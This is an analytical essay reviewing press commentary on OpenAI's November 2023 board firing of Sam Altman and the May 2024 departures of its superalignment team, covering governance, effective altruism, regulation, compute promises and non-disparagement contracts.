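Some investors' advocates still think directors' legal authority matters. In July 2026, Fried (2026) warned Wall Street Journal readers in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* that "mission" directors controlled both companies and could sacrifice shareholders' profits. His precedent was Ben & Jerry's. Unilever could not remove the ice-cream maker's independent directors, who could protect its social mission at Unilever's expense. Fried called that experiment a spectacular failure.

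### From the machine to the market

Klein took the most frightening part of the doomers' story, an off switch that doesn't work, and applied it to the market instead of the machine. "Capitalism is itself a kind of artificial intelligence," he wrote, and in that sense it had "copied OpenAI's code long ago".

He could have made the point literally, because Microsoft's contracts gave it copies of OpenAI's key source code, as the New York Times reported in a passage quoted in *AI: A Coup, a Cult, and Corporate Governance* (Stuttaford, 2023). Microsoft therefore already had the code when the directors intervened, without any machine having to escape.

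Klein's version is easier to believe because it requires only that investors, employees and rivals each act in their own interest. A reader who thinks human extinction is science fiction can still accept it, since it doesn't depend on superintelligence or hostile goals.

It also changes what the image can be used to show. In the original story the machine itself is the danger, but a market that nobody can stop is frightening only if it makes something dangerous. Klein's column therefore gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous, though it takes away one reassurance from people who already suspect that it might be: that somebody responsible could always stop it.

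### Whether governments could do better

Klein wrote that making sure AI serves humanity was always too important a job for companies, whatever their internal structure, and that it was "the job of governments, at least in theory." According to Platformer, OpenAI's founders considered a government-funded project in 2015 but saw no feasible way to set one up.

Klein was encouraged by the executive order on AI that President Biden had issued on 30 October 2023. It signalled that the government would pay particular attention to models above certain thresholds of complexity and computing power, as AI safety researchers had long asked. It also covered labelling AI-generated content, securing powerful models and tracking materials that could be used to make biological weapons. For the time being, though, it mostly called for reports and consultations.

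Even this outraged venture capitalists, some of whom accused the government of trying to "ban math". Two weeks later Britain said it would not regulate AI in the short term. France, Germany and Italy were resisting the European Union's proposed rules for the most powerful models.

Klein then imagined American regulators who see something that persuades them to crack down on the biggest models. The harm they fear has not happened and may never happen. Their evidence may come from a company's private data, which they cannot publish. The people who stand to lose money will argue loudly that the regulators are wrong. "To act early is to act without certainty," Klein wrote. If the regulators act anyway, other countries may see a chance to take the lead and invite the companies to move, as the Bahamas had attracted Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

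The FTX comparison is the weakest part of this argument. A cryptocurrency exchange can move with its staff and some laptops, but an AI company also needs enormous computing power. In November, OpenAI's employees had a much easier move available, to Microsoft, which already ran their computers. A law that applied to both companies would have kept them from escaping it that way. Klein's worry about acting on incomplete and private evidence is much harder to answer, and it applies to any regulator.

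His column ended with "There is no off switch", but his pessimism was conditional. He thought the world was "on a good track" if AI improved gradually enough for laws and companies to catch up. He was pessimistic if AI's capabilities kept rising exponentially, as many people in the industry expected.

### What the other columnists wanted instead

John Thornhill of the Financial Times also used the image of a switch, writing that OpenAI's organizational "kill switch" appeared to have fused. He thought it would be a "tragic mistake" to stop trying to hold the leaders of the most important AI companies to account. He admitted, though, that the new directors looked better suited to the ordinary duties of a company board, and that it was tempting to scrap the experiment of putting a charity in charge.

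Thornhill's reasons had more to do with corporate governance than with superintelligence. He argued that American business history is full of overly powerful chief executives and compliant boards, and that even a well-meaning boss might cut corners to be first to human-level AI. An entrepreneur close to OpenAI told him that the old board deserved its reputation for incompetence but had been "incredibly principled and brave", and doubted that a board of "normal tech people" would take safety seriously. Thornhill said it was up to the new board to prove otherwise, but did not say where it would get the leverage that the old one lacked.

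Stuttaford replied in National Review that nobody was proposing to abandon accountability, because AI companies would still answer to shareholders, the law and regulators. But shareholders mainly punish harm to the company, so harm to everyone else is left to the law and regulators, and Klein doubted both.

Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion was more interested in who would fill the empty seats. In the opening of her 24 November column, which Stuttaford quoted, she wrote that OpenAI's leaders had to work out what to do about "the nonprofit board that nearly killed them". They were already making the company more commercial, which was good for investors but contradicted its founding principles. She urged them to choose the remaining directors carefully, "and not just to look progressive".

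The three initial directors had a real choice to make, since they were to appoint up to six more. But if Klein and Levine were right, better directors would help only so far. More researchers might stay through a crisis under a board they respected, but OpenAI would still be renting Microsoft's computers. In Advisor Perspectives' *OpenAI Exposes the Clash of Governing Money and Mission* (2023), another columnist doubted that any board structure could oversee Altman and his devoted staff. Emilie Aguirre, a Duke University law professor who studies companies with both a social purpose and a profit motive, told the columnist that "no one has figured out a great or reliable way" to govern them.

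Less than two months before the board fired Altman, Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, asked Helen Toner at a technology conference whether she would really use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI. She demurred. After the firing, Newton wrote that the board "got almost everything wrong" but had been right to worry about the terms on which people build AI. He also blamed Altman, who had been launching or raising money for other ventures while running a company with a public mission. Newton thought Altman might have managed the board's concerns and still built a huge business if he had been content to do one job.

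Altman had told Bloomberg in June, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, told Wired that "they couldn't fire him, and that was bad". But Ord thought that if the board had been powerless all along, exposing this was probably a good thing.

Ord had a point, because Altman had spent the year presenting OpenAI's structure to governments as a safeguard, and a government that believed him had less reason to create safeguards of its own. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank in Brussels, concluded in Wired that "governments are the only ones who can say no to investors." That week, France, Germany and Italy proposed that the makers of the most general AI models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

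### Whether the firing made the race faster

Some writers thought the board had made matters worse. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argued in The Guardian that the turmoil would speed up the AI race. A technology analyst wrote in a Financial Times op-ed, which Today in the Markets carried as *The 'AI doomers' have lost this battle*, that "failed coups often accelerate the thing that they were trying to prevent." The analyst argued that the chaos had frightened hundreds of companies that had built products on OpenAI's models. They were now looking for alternatives from its rivals and from open-source projects that nobody controls, so AI would develop faster and with less control.

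This may well have happened to some extent, but the mechanism depends on customers staying frightened, and Altman was back within days. As Thornhill noted, the race had already accelerated since March, when hundreds of researchers signed an open letter calling for a pause. Acemoglu and Johnson, in the Los Angeles Times, blamed a habit of growing fast at a loss, which venture capital had created and Microsoft could now fund. With these other causes, it is hard to say how much the five days in November added to the race.

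Lee and Ord made a more defensible claim, that the firing moved power towards the largest companies. Lee expected Altman to end up stronger whether he stayed at Microsoft or went back to OpenAI, and thought Microsoft and Google might care even less about safety than OpenAI had. Ord said the race had been between laboratories whose founders, he believed, genuinely cared about the historic significance of their work, but was now also between some of the world's biggest companies. He called this "quite dangerous".

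Competition makes it hard for a company to stop even when its own people want to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go.

### Whether a better board could have won

A much simpler explanation is that the directors handled Altman's firing badly. They gave the public no reasons and had no plan for keeping the staff. The failure of one clumsy attempt does not mean that every attempt to stop an AI company must fail.

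Newton's reporting supports this. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, he wrote that the directors moved as soon as they had a majority because they expected Altman to use enormous resources against them if he learned of their plan. They were right about that, and moving quickly let them fire him. But it also left them unprepared for the employees' disbelief, which helped Altman return.

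Fortune (2023) called the board "fairly small and inexperienced", and governance experts disagreed about whether the structure could ever have worked. A columnist for the Indian newspaper Business Standard praised the directors' uncommon courage but thought they should have consulted Microsoft, since the decision might close the company. Consulting Microsoft would probably have made the week smoother, but it would also have warned the investor with the most to lose. A board that needs its main investor's approval is a weak check on commercial pressure.

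The board's worst loss may have been the support of Mira Murati, its first choice as interim chief executive. She had raised concerns with the directors about how Altman managed the company. Yet she was the first to sign the staff letter demanding his return, according to an article on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI in the Chinese magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志, 2026).

In June 2026, Murati said at a Bloomberg conference that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back (Phoenix Tech [凤凰网科技], 2026). Toner had testified that Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realize that her own choice would decide it. If Toner is right, the result was less settled than Klein thought, because Murati, whom the board had reason to count on, might have brought many of the staff with her if she had backed the board.

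Newton wrote that the board "was never going to win a fight with" Altman, even if it had explained itself well. Better preparation would not have removed Microsoft's leverage or the employees' financial stake. A well-run firing would most plausibly have left a smaller OpenAI without Altman, still dependent on Microsoft, while AI development continued both there and at a strong new competitor inside Microsoft.

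The board's legal authority was too weak to keep Altman out, but it gave the directors some bargaining power. Altman's side first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the board won concessions that made his victory only partial, including a say for the departing directors in choosing new ones. Newton reported in Platformer that the terms Altman accepted on Tuesday were worse than those he had on the day he was fired.

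The directors' silence is the hardest part to judge because it resembles the problem Klein foresaw for regulators. A few people with private information decide to act before any disaster has happened, and sometimes they can't give the proof that everyone with money at stake asks for. The OpenAI board probably could have given more proof, since Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence about Altman's honesty. A board worried about a secret model that had not yet hurt anyone might have much less to show.

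## November 2023: columns that blamed the board's fear of AI

While Klein and Thornhill worried that OpenAI's directors had been too weak, other columnists thought the directors' exaggerated fear of AI had nearly destroyed the leading company in the field. This view spread within days. On Tuesday 21 November, the day before Altman's return, The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that some people blamed "doomsayers" for OpenAI's undoing and wondered how the directors could have been so naive.

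Two groups that seldom agree blamed the board's fear of AI. Free-market writers thought this fear should have no part in a board's decisions, while critics of the technology industry thought it distracted people from harm the industry was already doing.

### The charge against effective altruism

Effective altruism was easy to criticize after Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction. In *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, Roberts (2023) remarked that for the second November in a row, a hot startup founded by a man named Sam had imploded. *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, called the directors' concern about AI safety the real story and attributed it to the movement's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley.

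The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023) tried to prove the connection by listing two board members' affiliations. McCauley sat on the British board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of an Oxford institute that studied threats to human survival. Toner had also worked at Open Philanthropy and spoken at effective altruism conferences. The op-ed concluded that "a tiny group of doomsayers hijacked OpenAI" to punish a heretic.

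The ties were real, and they make OpenAI's claim that no director was an effective altruist hard to defend, at least in McCauley's case. But the writer's argument that these ties caused the firing is weak. Because Lightcap's memo ruled out malfeasance, the writer infers that only ideology was left, but Lightcap also ruled out anything to do with safety practices in the same sentence. The writer also listed no ties for D'Angelo, and the board could not have acted without his vote.

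Emmett Shear's appointment is better evidence. Shear had said he wanted to cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two, and had posted that he would rather the Nazis ruled the world forever than "flip a coin on the end of all value". The directors probably wouldn't have hired him if they thought such fears were silly. Still, they had first made Murati interim chief executive, and Shear took the job on condition that OpenAI could keep selling its models. His appointment suggests that the directors were comfortable with a chief executive who feared AI, but it doesn't show that they fired Altman for not fearing it enough.

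The comparison with Bankman-Fried also gets the roles wrong. He was both the founder and an effective altruist, and nobody at his company stopped him. At OpenAI, people with ties to effective altruism removed Sam Altman, a founder who they thought was misleading them and who had called the movement "incredibly flawed".

### Stuttaford's case for an ordinary company

Stuttaford made the fullest case against the directors in National Review, a conservative magazine. He thought the board had revealed its motive in the last paragraph of its announcement, where it mentioned OpenAI's "dramatic growth" and then its own duty to preserve the mission. He called effective altruism "a cult, or something adjacent to one", and linked it to longtermism, the view that people must weigh the interests of far-future generations when deciding what to do today. Longtermists care especially about preventing disasters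 that would stop those generations from being born. Stuttaford thought any company that accepted this view would stagnate.

He granted that there were legitimate reasons to worry about AI, that some people at OpenAI were truly afraid of it, and that Altman had publicly said he was too. But he thought "apocalypticism ought to have no place in a board room". The independent directors owned no shares and so had no stake in OpenAI's growth. That would make them a useful conscience in most companies, but at OpenAI, where their duty was to humanity, it meant they might sacrifice the business and its investors.

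Stuttaford wanted OpenAI to become a conventional company that tried to earn a return for its shareholders. He thought it should "junk" the part of its charter about putting humanity first and leave elected governments to decide what was good for humanity. He expected more regulation and accepted it, as long as it was mostly "guardrails rather than roadblocks".

He had a point about legitimacy, since nobody outside OpenAI had chosen these directors and "benefits all of humanity" is vague enough to justify almost anything. But he was unfair to call them a "self-appointed priesthood", because Altman was on the board when Toner joined it in 2021. Altman welcomed her "emphasis on safety" as critical to the mission, according to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview republished by Kanebridge News. A conventional board that thought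 Altman was misleading it might also have fired him, although it would probably have spoken to the investors first.

Stuttaford was less convincing about the danger itself. He argued that the more AI companies build, the more everyone learns about what can go wrong and how to fix it. Aviation became safer in roughly this way, as engineers investigated one crash after another. But this works only if the failures are small enough to survive. The people he called doomers think a sufficiently capable AI could fail in a way nobody recovers from, and he did not explain why he thought they were wrong.

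He also warned that a pause in AI development could help Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, particularly if the doomers were right about AI's destructive power. That is a good argument if the danger is a weapon its owner can control, but an AI that nobody can control would endanger whoever built it first as much as everyone else.

Stuttaford also saw "magical thinking" in Toner's remark that AI was closer to alchemy than to rocket science. Toner explained the comparison in testimony for the Musk trial, which Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) covered for The Verge. She said developers throw things together to see what happens and have no clear-cut way to test whether the result is safe. She was complaining, as a sceptic might, that the field had too little science.

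### An investor's version

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, was much ruder. He wrote an op-ed for The Information before Altman returned as CEO, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI* includes a long extract. He mocked Toner's job title and accused the directors of misapplying their "religion of 'effective altruism'". He argued that they could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

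Khosla rated the risk of sentient AI destroying the world as vanishingly small, like that of an asteroid strike. He rated global biowarfare as a medium risk. The large risks he listed were a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and AI that manipulates voters. He compared AI to the steam engine, saying AI would multiply expertise as the engine had multiplied the power of human muscle.

Khosla gave no reason for thinking the chance of catastrophe was "minuscule". His comparison to the steam engine doesn't support the claim, because it assumes that AI will remain a tool, which the other side doubts. Even a small chance of extinction could matter a great deal because of the number of people affected. Khosla reasoned this way about the benefits when he multiplied a hoped-for gain by the world's population.

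Khosla's financial stake is a reason to check his argument, but it does not refute it. His complaint about the board is harder to take seriously. According to a Semafor report that Stuttaford quoted, Khosla had dismissed worries about OpenAI's structure with "who freaking cares?" at a conference in the days before the firing.

He also argued that the best companies follow their founders, and that the benefits of good founders "far outweigh the risks of bad ones". Even if that is true on average, it does not help a board decide what to do about a particular founder it no longer believes. Andrew Orlowski, a Daily Telegraph business columnist, pointed out in UnHerd (2023) that Elizabeth Holmes and Bankman-Fried, both convicted of fraud, were founders too, and that their boards were either negligent or did not exist.

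Orlowski mocked OpenAI as "a compromise between piety and profit", but he was at least as hard on the investors. Rising interest rates had already ended the crazes for cryptocurrency and alternative proteins, so venture capitalists badly needed AI to succeed and needed Altman to make that happen. They backed him without knowing whether he had lied to his board, and Orlowski concluded that "they don't like to look too closely at what they're buying."

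The most confident dismissal of the danger came a few weeks later from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. Its *The Fifth Wave* put the chance of human extinction from AI at "approximately 0, rounded to the nearest millionth of a percent". It argued that people would see the danger coming, that companies would stop any menacing AI at once for fear of a scandal, and that somebody would turn the machine off if all else failed.

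No one can justify a figure that precise for a technology that does not exist yet. The week at OpenAI also gave little reason to believe that companies are ready to stop. Whatever the directors' reasons were, investors and staff overruled them in less than five days. But the essay gives the best one-line description of the quarrel, as a fight between people who think AI is "a terrifying threat to humanity" and people who think it is "a super terrifying threat".

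### What the staff's threat revealed

Stuttaford had one piece of evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the directors. Almost the whole staff had threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he doubted that anyone who thought AI might end the world would do that. They were ready to keep building AI for one of the world's largest companies, even though they understood the technology and might have been expected to fear it most.

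The argument fails for Sutskever, the employee whose beliefs are best known, because he could fear AI and still want OpenAI to survive. He co-led the superalignment team and signed the letter. According to Fortune (2026), he said at the trial that he signed because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may not have been sincere either. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) summarized a Business Insider report that current and former staff disliked the idea of working at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. They also stood to lose the planned sale of their shares. According to Wccftech, which relayed the same report, a former employee called the threat a bluff, and others had felt pressure to sign the letter.

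If the staff were bluffing when they threatened to quit, their signatures are weak evidence of what they believed about AI, and the directors look less foolish for holding out. The directors never learned whether people would really quit, though the Irish Times reported that on Monday night they were prepared to test it, even with nearly all the staff against them and investors exploring legal action.

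Loyalty mattered as well as money. In a post that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted, Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, insisted that "This is not a civil war" and wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be no OpenAI left to govern. In Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* (2024), Toner attributes much of the support to fear, saying that employees had seen Altman retaliate against people. She had an obvious interest in believing this, but nearly everyone at the company had signed, so a missing name would have been easy to notice.

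Stuttaford's argument does work against one claim, that OpenAI was full of people who expected the world to end soon and thought Altman was hastening it. Few people who believed that would have signed the letter. But the letter doesn't show how many employees thought there was a five or ten percent chance of disaster and preferred to be where they could influence decisions.

### "Consistent with the mission"

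A remark about letting OpenAI be destroyed did the directors more harm than anything their critics wrote. In the staff letter, as quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, employees complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." In the next paragraph they called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer repeated the remark as the position of the whole board. By the time Stuttaford wrote, the New York Times had attributed it to Toner.

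Toner described the circumstances to the Wall Street Journal in December. During the negotiations, a lawyer for OpenAI had told the directors that if the company fell apart, they would be in breach of their fiduciary duties, the legal obligations directors owe to an organization. Toner replied that the company's collapse "would actually be consistent with the mission," which startled some of the executives in the room. She said the lawyer was trying to claim that it would be illegal for the directors not to resign immediately.

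Toner told the Journal that she had taken the lawyer's warning as an "intimidation tactic". She had meant that OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, did not by definition require OpenAI to exist. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going. Sutskever later recalled under oath that executives, not a lawyer, had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. He remembered Toner's reply as even blunter than the version people quote.

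Skeet, the ethicist who had defended the firing, called Toner's remark a "dramatic retort" but also considered it an honest statement of how the directors saw their duty. She wrote that the founders had created the board to take the profit motive out of the decision, and that the employees might simply be more interested in profit. OpenAI's charter supports Toner, because the company accepted in it that it might one day have to give way. It promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to building safe AGI, and to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build it.

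Stuttaford considered only the investors, observing drily that Toner's words were "unlikely to prove reassuring" to them. But the investors had signed an agreement that the mission came before their money. The employees had a better complaint, because they had spent years on this work and a director seemed to be calmly telling them that its destruction might be fine.

Toner was right that OpenAI's collapse could in principle serve the mission, and a board that could never let the company fail would have had nothing to bargain with. It is less clear that a collapse would have served the mission that weekend, since much the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

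In *Dialogue on the Claim*, two people who both fear an AI catastrophe debated the firing while Altman still seemed to be going to Microsoft. One was delighted and argued that OpenAI's collapse would be good for humanity. The company that arguably led the race to AGI was out of the race, and its most ambitious people were moving to a bureaucracy where, this participant thought, talented researchers accomplish little. The other replied that Microsoft had more money, fewer scruples and every reason to leave Altman alone. A cheerful postscript added 36 hours later, with events moving the other way, conceded that the first participant's model had "got downweighted quickly".

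The principle behind Toner's remark was defensible, but it was diplomatically reckless to voice it at such a terrible moment, to people who needed to hear that she cared whether their company survived. The remark does not prove that she wanted OpenAI destroyed, and the directors' attempts to find a new chief executive suggest that she did not.

### Fear as a distraction from power

Kenan Malik had no sympathy for Khosla's side, but he also thought the fear of extinction was overblown. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, an Observer column he republished on his own site, Malik (2023) argued that technology's leading figures are enormously confident in themselves and deeply pessimistic about everyone else, so that expecting an apocalypse has become almost compulsory among them. Altman once told the New Yorker that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks ready, and land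 in Big Sur to fly to.

Malik thought these people feared AI because they overestimated it. He argued that ChatGPT predicted the next word so well that people imagined they were conversing with it, but that it did not grasp what the words meant. He quoted Grady Booch, a senior IBM scientist, who thought AGI would not arrive even in the lifetime of "your children's children". Malik was judging the chatbots of 2023, and that judgement has aged worse than the rest of his column.

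Malik thought that whoever "aligns" an AI has to take sides in political disputes, and that calling this "alignment" makes a political choice look like an engineering one. Silicon Valley wanted AI to follow human values, but people disagree about what those values are. Some would restrict speech to protect people from harm online, while others think free speech matters more. Rules against disinformation can also give technology companies even more power to police the public.

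Malik went further and claimed that biased algorithms are already aligned with human values, since they learn discrimination from data about a discriminatory world. This confuses what people have done with what they want. If a bank wants to lend fairly, but its software learns from old records to turn down minority applicants, alignment researchers would call that a failure of alignment. They are working on how to make a system do what anybody intends, while Malik is concerned with whose intentions should count. A society needs an answer to both questions, but deciding whose intentions should count is little use if nobody can make a system follow them.

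De Kai made a similar complaint in a New York Times guest essay, "The Fight Over A.I. Safety Is a Red Herring". De Kai, a computer science professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who had built an early online translator, wrote that OpenAI's handful of leaders could not agree on their own goals, so it was hard to see how anyone could align AI with the goals of all humanity. The Salt Lake Tribune also ran the essay, under the title *Should A.I. accelerate?*

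De Kai thought his fellow AI researchers overlooked this because of how they usually build systems. They choose an objective function, a mathematical measure of success, and train the system to score as highly as possible on it. This tempts them to treat safety as one more quantity to maximize, but nobody has a function for the trade-off between liberty and equality, or between free speech and protection from harmful speech.

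De Kai thought AI was dangerous, though the headline makes him sound as if he considered it harmless. "The Oppenheimer moment is real," he wrote. Techniques that he and others had invented for translation were now spreading polarization and misinformation on social media, which he considered an existential threat to democracy. He called the choice between speed and safety a red herring. He wanted to speed up AI that helps people understand each other and slow down the release of AI that feeds them conspiracy theories.

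His own career shows how difficult that would be, since the same methods produced both. A government can restrict a particular product, such as a recommendation algorithm, but slowing research that is useful for everything is much harder. This is especially true of a general-purpose model like the one behind ChatGPT, which can write propaganda as well as translate a letter.

Malik ended by arguing that a few people already rule over the majority with the help of technology, and that they find it convenient to treat problems as technological instead of social and to place them in the future. Stuttaford reported a similar suspicion from the right, that AI companies talked up the danger to get regulations that would keep out new competitors. Either explanation could be true of Altman's speeches, but neither fits the events of that week very well. The people with the most money and power, including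 Khosla, were trying to get rid of the directors they associated with the fear of extinction, not promoting that fear.

### How far the directors' conduct counts

Whether AI could kill everyone depends on how capable it becomes and whether people can control it. The four directors could still be right about that danger even if they misjudged their employees. These columnists mostly judged the directors' conduct rather than the danger itself.

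Yet the directors' conduct is fair evidence on whether people who fear AI should have authority over it, which many of them were asking for. They wanted boards that could overrule investors, and in some cases the power to halt development. Effective altruists in particular presented themselves as unusually careful about consequences. But the Journal reported that the directors were surprised by the employees' willingness to leave and by how far the managers sided with Altman. Those were the most important consequences of their decision, and they came within three days.

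Even people with serious complaints about Altman thought the board had handled him badly. Robertson and colleagues reported from the trial that Murati testified he had undermined her and set executives against each other. She still wanted him back, because the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about its reasons.

The directors' defenders reply that the columnists misidentified the board's motive. Toner told the Journal that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of safety. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called the contrast between safety and trust itself a red herring, since a board that cannot trust what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety or anything else. Mowshowitz wrote on his newsletter thezvi that if later reporting was accurate, any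 responsible board would have voted to remove Altman. If they are right, the firing was ordinary governance, badly carried out, and Stuttaford and Khosla wrongly attributed a dispute about honesty to a theory about superintelligence.

The directors were partly responsible for that mistake. They did not properly explain their decision, so their critics attributed it to the most colourful thing they knew about them, their fear of AI. Most people cannot check the technical arguments about AI themselves and have to decide whom to trust. When the best-known people warning about AI looked secretive and incompetent for a week, their warnings were bound to lose credibility with them, whether or not they should have.

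The gloomier participant in the *Dialogue* predicted this and described how it might do harm. In this scenario, researchers outside OpenAI discover something important about controlling advanced AI, though using it would make models more expensive. They take it to Jan Leike, who is convinced but annoyed, because he feels burned by the firing. Sutskever is also sympathetic. But their colleagues remember "the doomers who tried to fire Sam Altman and didn't explain why", and nobody wants to pay for the doomers' idea. The other participant thought this was the kind of embarrassment that feels enormous to those involved and matters little to anyone else. Within six months, Leike and Sutskever had both left OpenAI.

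## May 2024: the safety team's exit as an alarm, and the claim that the safety movement had died

Jan Leike announced his resignation in two words on Tuesday 14 May 2024 and gave his reasons that Friday in a series of posts on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. The team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and research he considered crucial was getting "harder and harder" to do. At OpenAI, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

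Leike made specific complaints, some of which reporters could check, whereas the directors who fired Altman had given the public one vague sentence. The following week, the law professor Peter Salib called the resignations "alarm bells", while the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the AI safety movement had died. Cowen's column did not mention the resignations.

### What the people who left said

Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that Leike ended his posts with an appeal to the staff who remained. He asked them to "learn to feel the AGI", which had been Sutskever's chant, and told them he was counting on them to change the company's culture. He did not urge them to follow him. He complained that OpenAI was not preparing properly for what it planned to build, but he did not claim that it had already built something dangerous.

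Sutskever, by contrast, said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. He called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and endorsed his successor, Jakub Pachocki. Hetzner thought he was leaving for a personal project, which Sutskever promised to describe later, and not because he was worried about safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". In the Vox report, *I lost trust*, Samuel (2024) wrote that the company had been losing safety-minded employees for months and was now "positively hemorrhaging them". Kokotajlo's judgment was about OpenAI's executives, and he could have reached it without learning anything new about the technology.

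Two former directors added their criticism in an op-ed in late May, and current and former employees followed with an open letter in June. Departures also continued, and in August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

### Contracts that bought silence

Until then, few former employees had spoken so openly. Kelsey Piper (2024) found one likely reason in another report for Vox, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, which described the agreement that OpenAI gave people to sign when they left. It included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate the agreement.

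Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned at OpenAI. In a passage Willison quoted, Piper wrote that these shares were likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI was valued at about $80 billion at the time, and employees of such companies often receive most of their pay in shares.

Altman soon apologized in a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Piper then reported on company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Altman had signed some of them, though he may not have read them. OpenAI promised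 not to cancel vested equity and said it would release former staff from the non-disparagement terms.

If a contract meant that criticism could cost former employees millions of dollars, their silence or polite praise is weak evidence of what they thought. Sutskever may have meant every word of his farewell, but outsiders did not know what he had signed. Kokotajlo had refused to sign and believed he was putting his shares at risk, so his criticism deserves more weight than an ordinary complaint about a former employer.

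A company that sold accounting software could have used the same contract, and it would have been just as bad, so none of this is evidence about AI itself.

### The missing computing power

Leike's complaint about computing power was the easiest to check, because OpenAI had promised his team a specific share, 20 percent. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team of about 25 people did not get it. Between quarterly budgets, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra time on graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. Senior managers routinely refused the superalignment team's requests, although the team was using far less than 20 percent. Kahn's sources said Mira Murati was among the people who made these decisions.

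The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem people would face with superhuman AI. But one source said the shortage had held up its more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after the attempt to fire Altman. If they are right, the board's move helped to worsen it, because Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and he had been the only member of the safety team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the problem had existed from the start, which would mean that OpenAI had never taken its promise very seriously.

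The promise was also vague. According to one source, nobody told the team whether a fifth "over the next four years" meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

On the most generous reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when Leike resigned, because the large final instalment was not due until the year beginning in July 2026. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so there was no team left to receive that instalment.

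### The case for closing the team

In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman described a different way of making AI safe, with "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would concentrate on the models it was building at the time and do less theoretical work on controlling much stronger ones.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, defended the closure on other grounds. He argued that a separate safety team creates conflict with the rest of the company, and that its members end up ticking boxes and policing their colleagues. He thought it would be better to make safety part of every team's work, though he accepted that this reasoning did not apply to basic research.

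That exception covers most of the superalignment team's purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, who called Ball's defence the most thoughtful he had seen, made this objection in *AI #65*. The team was supposed to prepare for a kind of failure nobody had yet encountered, and its members could not do that by helping to improve the next product. Mowshowitz also thought OpenAI was moving resources from safety to making its models more capable, rather than to another kind of safety work.

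Ball's argument works better for problems with existing chatbots. If ChatGPT gives people dangerous medical advice, the engineers who build it are probably the right people to fix it, and they can see whether the fix worked. Leike and Sutskever had set up their team because they expected that people would eventually be unable to judge an AI's work well enough to tell whether a fix had worked.

In September 2024 Altman announced the leader of a new "mission alignment" team, which was to promote OpenAI's goal of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company eventually broke up this team too and moved its seven members elsewhere. OpenAI might have done this because it agreed with Ball or because it had lost interest.

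### Salib's alarm bells

Peter Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston, made the most careful argument that the resignations should worry people. His op-ed for the legal and national security site Lawfare, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024), came out on 22 May, five days after the team's closure became public.

Salib pointed out that OpenAI itself had repeatedly said AI could destroy humanity. He argued that a company that believes this and then closes the team responsible for preventing it is reckless by its own standards, whether or not the belief is correct.

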